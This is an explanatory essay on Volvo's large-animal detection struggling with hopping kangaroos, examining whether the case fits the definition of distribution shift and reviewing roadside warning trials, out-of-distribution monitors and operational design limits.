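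ANCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for Australia and New Zealand, does not appear to test braking for animals, so buyers can't use its ratings to find out whether a car detects kangaroos. ANCAP's *Volvo EX90* (2025) lists automatic emergency braking for other cars, for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, at junctions, in reverse and in head-on situations, but not for animals. A carmaker whose cars reliably braked for kangaroos would therefore probably gain no points for it, which weakens the commercial case for a feature that matters mainly in one country.

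### Cameras beside the road

The New South Wales government is trying to warn drivers without relying on their cars. In 2025 the NSW Government's *Wildlife protection at the heart of road technology trials* announced that engineers would train cameras at a site in Western Sydney to identify kangaroos, koalas and wombats, and link the cameras to roadside signs. *AI-Assisted Roadside Signage Trial to Reduce Wildlife Vehicle Collisions* (Ravallion, 2026), a conference abstract by a specialist at the state's transport agency, describes the agency's later trial on the Monaro Highway, south of Canberra. Thermal and optical cameras monitor the road and its edges, and when the software detects an animal, a sign lights up and advises drivers to slow down.

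*Animal Warning System That May Save Lives Begins Trial on Australian Highway* (Vázquez, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the trial was running on a 300-metre stretch near Michelago. A local wildlife carer had counted up to 30 dead kangaroos there.

Detecting animals is easier with a fixed camera than with one in a car. The background stays the same, and engineers can tune the system to one place. It also does not need to measure distance precisely, since the sign shows the same message wherever the animal is on the stretch of road. The software can also improve on site, as *Endangered Alert* (2024) showed with cassowaries, which are large flightless birds. The project repeatedly retrained its detector on field images that the software had labelled itself, producing ten models before and during an on-road trial in May and June 2024. Besides those images, it had only 89 ordinary pictures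 of cassowaries from the internet, which suggests that a shortage of labelled animal pictures need not prevent a detector from working.

The drawback is that each installation protects only a few hundred metres of road, so the method suits known black spots and can't replace a detector that travels with the car. Drivers also have to obey the sign. The agency will judge the Monaro trial mainly by whether vehicles hit fewer animals, and Ravallion lists drivers' responses and equipment reliability as secondary measures.

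## Whether the case is an example of distribution shift

Within days of Pickett's interview, writers were drawing general lessons from the kangaroo problem. Mobile World Live concluded that companies need to verify their systems in all possible environments, because Volvo had tested its detection where moose live and then found in Australia that it could not recognise marsupials. No company could test in literally every environment. Checking the common animals in each country where a car is sold is a much smaller job, and Volvo had begun it by 2015.

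Later that month, Johnson and Schwab (2017) interviewed Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, for *Driverless cars can’t figure out kangaroos*. He said vision systems could handle deer and moose partly because people had worked hard on detecting those animals, and that companies would have to train cars for each country they entered. He also thought a kangaroo's changing shape made it hard for even a very good system to tell the animal from a plastic bag in the wind.

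Simon Burton, a director of vehicle safety at the parts supplier Bosch, began a series of posts on automated driving with the kangaroo case in *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (University of York, 2020). He used it to illustrate what he called functional sufficiency, a system's ability to interpret its surroundings correctly and decide safely. A car can lack this even if nothing in it is broken and it fully meets its specification.

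ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), an international standard, covers the resulting hazards under the name "functional insufficiency", which can mean an incomplete specification or poor performance. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, calls the circumstance that sets off the unsafe behaviour a "triggering condition", which in Volvo's case would be a kangaroo in mid-hop. These terms suit the case well because they apply whether the flaw was in the training data, a rule an engineer wrote or a specification that left out kangaroos. For the same reason, they don't indicate what Volvo should have changed.

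No published work appears to call the Volvo case distribution shift or an out-of-distribution input, so applying either term is mostly an interpretation. Shane (2019) seems to come closest, in *Many of us thought we’d be riding around in AI-driven cars*. She wrote that the AI had apparently never encountered anything that hopped, and that cars will inevitably encounter things that were not in their training data. That describes an out-of-distribution input, a single input unlike those the developers used.

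### Errors in the retellings

Shane also wrongly attributed the episode to Volkswagen. Most of the other errors in later accounts exaggerate Volvo's surprise, which makes the case look more like a failure on unfamiliar data.

Magnusson had named hopping as a problem in about 2013, and Volvo's team filmed at Tidbinbilla in 2015, on a trip the company announced that October. Burton, however, wrote that the Swedish designers had "not necessarily anticipated" kangaroos and that Volvo started testing its automated driving systems in Australia in 2017. Allianz's *The future is autonomous* (2021) dated the Tidbinbilla trip to 2017 and attributed the problem to the animals' sudden changes of direction, although it also quoted Pickett's remark about distance. The World Economic Forum's 2017 account gave the correct year for the trip.

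According to GrabCAD (2017), the hopping exposed a weakness that Volvo did not know existed. This is wrong about kangaroos in general, since Magnusson had expected trouble with jumping. It could be right about the distance error, because Magnusson did not explain what kind of trouble, and Pickett spoke of the changing distance as something "we've noticed".

Chander (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, wrote in *Kangaroos can teach humans a lesson about AI* that Volvo had identified and fixed the problem and had opened a large animal training centre in Australia. Nothing Volvo has published supports either claim, and the one about the centre may be a garbled account of the filming trip. His legal argument, which does not depend on these claims, is that a carmaker advertising large animal detection in Australia without checking that it worked there would risk fines and lawsuits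 under existing law.

### What the term means

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build a system and the data it meets in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the data by a joint probability distribution P(x, y). Here x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct label for it, such as "large animal". The distribution gives the probability of each combination of image and label. A shift has occurred if:

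P(x, y) in development ≠ P(x, y) in use

Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), the difference can come from the inputs, from the correct answer for a given input, or from both. In a covariate shift, only the inputs change. Hodge and her colleagues give the example of software trained on daytime images and then used at night. They also mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, which is much like a Swedish car in Australia.

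They call a shift semantic when it involves the labels. A new class of object may appear, or the correct label for the same input may change (a concept shift).

Whether a kangaroo is a new class depends on the labels in Volvo's software. If the software had a single label for large animals, a kangaroo was an unusual member of an existing class, and only the inputs changed. If it had separate labels for moose, deer and horses, none of them was correct for a kangaroo, so the kangaroo was a new class. Volvo's name for the function suggests a single label, but the company has not published its list of labels.

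Researchers define distribution shift differently. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, reserves "distributional shift" for cases where the set of labels stays the same, so its definition would cover the kangaroo only if Volvo used a single label for large animals. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, would probably class it as a semantic case either way. Their semantic category includes both unfamiliar versions of known objects and entirely new ones, and they give an unfamiliar animal in front of the car as an example of a novel object.

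Under any of these definitions, a detector that works well in one country may not work as well in another. Suppose a detector recognises 90 per cent of moose and deer but only 10 per cent of kangaroos. In Sweden it would find 90 of every 100 large animals. On roads where nine in ten large animals are kangaroos and the rest are as easy to detect as moose, the same software would find only 18 of every 100. These detection rates are invented because Volvo published none.

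### How well the label fits each part of the system

The term "distribution shift" fits the image recogniser best. Volvo's engineers built it mainly on moose and other northern animals, and Volvo's printed material for the 2017 cars did not mention kangaroos. A difference between training and use can matter a lot. When Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi built a kangaroo detector in 2018, their smaller network did far worse on real kangaroos than on artificial images like those it had learned from.

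Volvo had plenty of kangaroo footage by 2017, which complicates the question. If Pickett was describing experimental software that had already trained on this footage, the main problem was that kangaroos are hard for a model to learn to recognise, rather than a lack of data. Hodge and her colleagues distinguish between systems that fail because their developers collected too few examples and systems that fail because the model did not learn properly from the examples it had.

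The system's expectation of a "normal pattern of movement" is a less clear example of distribution shift. A hop was outside the software's data if it learned that pattern from recordings of walking moose, but if an engineer wrote the pattern as a rule, the rule was incomplete. The manual also warned that the car might miss any large animal that was running, which would include a moose in Sweden. The failure in Australia was therefore not completely new, though it was probably more common there. That is still a shift, but a less dramatic one than meeting a hopping animal for the first time.

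The problem may also lie in how a kangaroo moves, even if it looks ordinary in every frame. Schmidt and his colleagues assess one image at a time and leave changes over time to future work, so their method could miss an unfamiliar gait.

The distance error, which made the case famous, is the weakest example of distribution shift. If Volvo's software used the ground-plane formula, it assumed that an animal's feet were on a flat road. That assumption fails for any animal in the air, including a deer jumping a fence in Sweden. The weakness would come from the assumption itself, although Gilboy argued that moose had hidden it by staying level.

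The error can be forced to fit the definition of distribution shift. Let x be how far below the horizon the animal's feet appear in the picture, and y the animal's distance. As long as every animal has its feet on the road, each value of x corresponds to one distance. When a kangaroo hops, the same x corresponds to a shorter distance, so P(y | x) has changed, which would be a concept shift.

Calling the case distribution shift suggests that retraining would fix it, but retraining would not work if the software uses only the height of the animal's feet in the picture. A kangaroo's feet in mid-hop appear at the same height as the feet of an animal standing further away, so the software can't distinguish the two, however many kangaroo pictures its developers add. It needs more information, such as a radar reading or the position of the animal's shadow.

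"Distribution shift" would be a fairer label if Volvo's software learned the flat-road rule from training pictures and nobody at Volvo wrote it. MonoDepth, the network that van Dijk and de Croon tested, learned a similar rule that way. If Volvo's software did too, pictures of airborne animals labelled with accurate distances might teach it to use other cues as well. Pictures labelled only "kangaroo" would still not correct its distance estimates.

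### Foresight, the manual and unfinished software

The case can be an example of distribution shift even though Volvo anticipated the problem, because distribution shift is a difference in data, and engineers can know about it in advance. Magnusson's warning shows that Volvo's engineers had thought about kangaroos, contrary to the popular story. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, makes a similar point in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* about edge cases, the unusual situations that self-driving cars handle badly. Koopman defines an edge case by its scarcity in the training data, so a kangaroo can be one even where kangaroos are common on the road.

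A better objection is that the manual excluded large animals that run or move quickly. A hopping kangaroo was therefore arguably outside the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. Hodge and her colleagues would put a Chinese traffic sign outside the domain of a car developed for Europe, but they treat a rare European sign as inside it, even if the training data barely covers that sign.

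A kangaroo in Sweden would be like the Chinese sign. A kangaroo in Australia is harder to exclude, because Volvo sold the cars there and drivers can't choose how the animals move. The warning in the manual matters for what Volvo promised its customers, but an input can be outside both the stated limits and the training data. The warning also did not make the car safer around kangaroos.

It also matters whether Pickett was describing a finished product. If Volvo's engineers found the error while running experimental software on their own recordings, nobody had relied on that software, and the case shows development working as it should. Hodge and her colleagues would still count it as a shift, since they include test data that differs from the training data, but it would be a weak example of a system failing after release.

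Matthews said the problem was in the S90 and XC90 themselves. If he was right, Australian owners were already driving cars with the flaw, although the coverage includes no reports of a crash caused by it. The flaw would endanger drivers who had come to rely on the function, which is also the harm Chander had in mind.

### More data or a different measurement

If the recogniser's training data lacked kangaroos, the obvious remedy is to add them. By Schmidt and his colleagues' definition, a situation stops being a corner case once the training data covers it, but that does not guarantee that the software will handle it correctly. Koopman cites a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its driverless taxis to stop for school buses. He speculates that unwanted behaviour is harder to correct in software that learns the whole driving task at once. He also argues that there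 are too many rare situations for any company to collect them all.

Kangaroos are a known and common animal, so collecting data makes more sense for them than for most surprises. The distance error needs a separate fix, such as lidar or better use of the radar that the 2017 cars already had.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also add software that flags inputs unlike the training data. Guidance from the University of York states that a system will not understand a category missing from its training, but should identify the parts of a scene it does not understand. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving planner that accounts for its own uncertainty and can ask an expert driver for help when no action seems safe. The planner recovered from some shifts but not all.

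Newer methods are meant to detect more kinds of change. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, from January 2025, uses large, general-purpose vision models to flag both altered conditions and new kinds of object. Schmidt and his colleagues use separate checks for the two, because fog alters the whole image while an unknown animal occupies a small part of it. A kangaroo on an otherwise ordinary road would need the check for new kinds of object.

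The evidence for such monitors has limited relevance to kangaroos. According to the 2024 survey, most papers on distributional shift test their detectors by adding artificial disturbances to images or simulating different weather and light. A monitor that does well on those tests may still miss a new animal.

Volvo has supported research of this kind, providing funding and a supervisor for Chen and Wang's (2025) master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*. They trained an object detector on scenes from one town in a driving simulator. For each new image, they measured how far its features (the numbers the network computes in its hidden layers) were from those of the training images.

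The training scenes mostly scored between 180 and 200, scenes from other simulated towns between 220 and 260, and unrelated pictures, including some of animals, between 260 and 280. Chen and Wang proposed treating anything above about 240 as unfamiliar. That threshold is in the middle of the range for other towns, so the monitor would flag many ordinary streets along with the unrelated pictures. A similar monitor trained in Sweden might flag an Australian road before any kangaroo appeared on it.

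The thesis reports that removing flagged images improved detection by 24.6 per cent. The measure was the overlap between detected and real objects, where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match. The average rose from 0.0284 to 0.0354, both close to zero. It rose because Chen and Wang had removed some of the worst images from the average, not because the detector had improved. They ran no road tests, and the animal pictures were unrelated images, not animals in traffic. The thesis shows that the method can separate very different sets of pictures, but gives almost no reason to think the method would flag a kangaroo beside a highway.

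Even with a reliable monitor, the car would still need to choose how to respond. If it braked for everything unfamiliar, it would brake for Magnusson's plastic bags. Koopman notes that driverless taxis can call a remote human assistant, who may need tens of seconds to understand the situation. At highway speed, the car would reach the kangaroo long before then. Warning the driver would be quicker than calling an assistant, and a false warning would do less harm than braking needlessly.

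A monitor of this kind might miss the distance error. If the software had learned to recognise a kangaroo in mid-hop, the monitor would treat the image as familiar, and the car would still calculate the wrong distance. Comparing the camera's distance estimate with the radar's would be a more direct check, provided the software matched both readings to the same animal.

### Restricting where the system operates

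Burton advised narrowing the operational design domain until the developer can make a convincing case that the system is safe inside it. Carmakers already do this with some automated functions. Schmidt and his colleagues note that BMW and Daimler systems that take over the driving work only in traffic jams, where a kangaroo is unlikely to hop past at speed.

A driverless taxi company could likewise start in central Sydney and avoid country roads at dusk, because it controls where its cars go. Volvo couldn't control where owners drove their S90s. Switching off Large Animal Detection in kangaroo country would have removed any help it could give, and owners could still have driven there.
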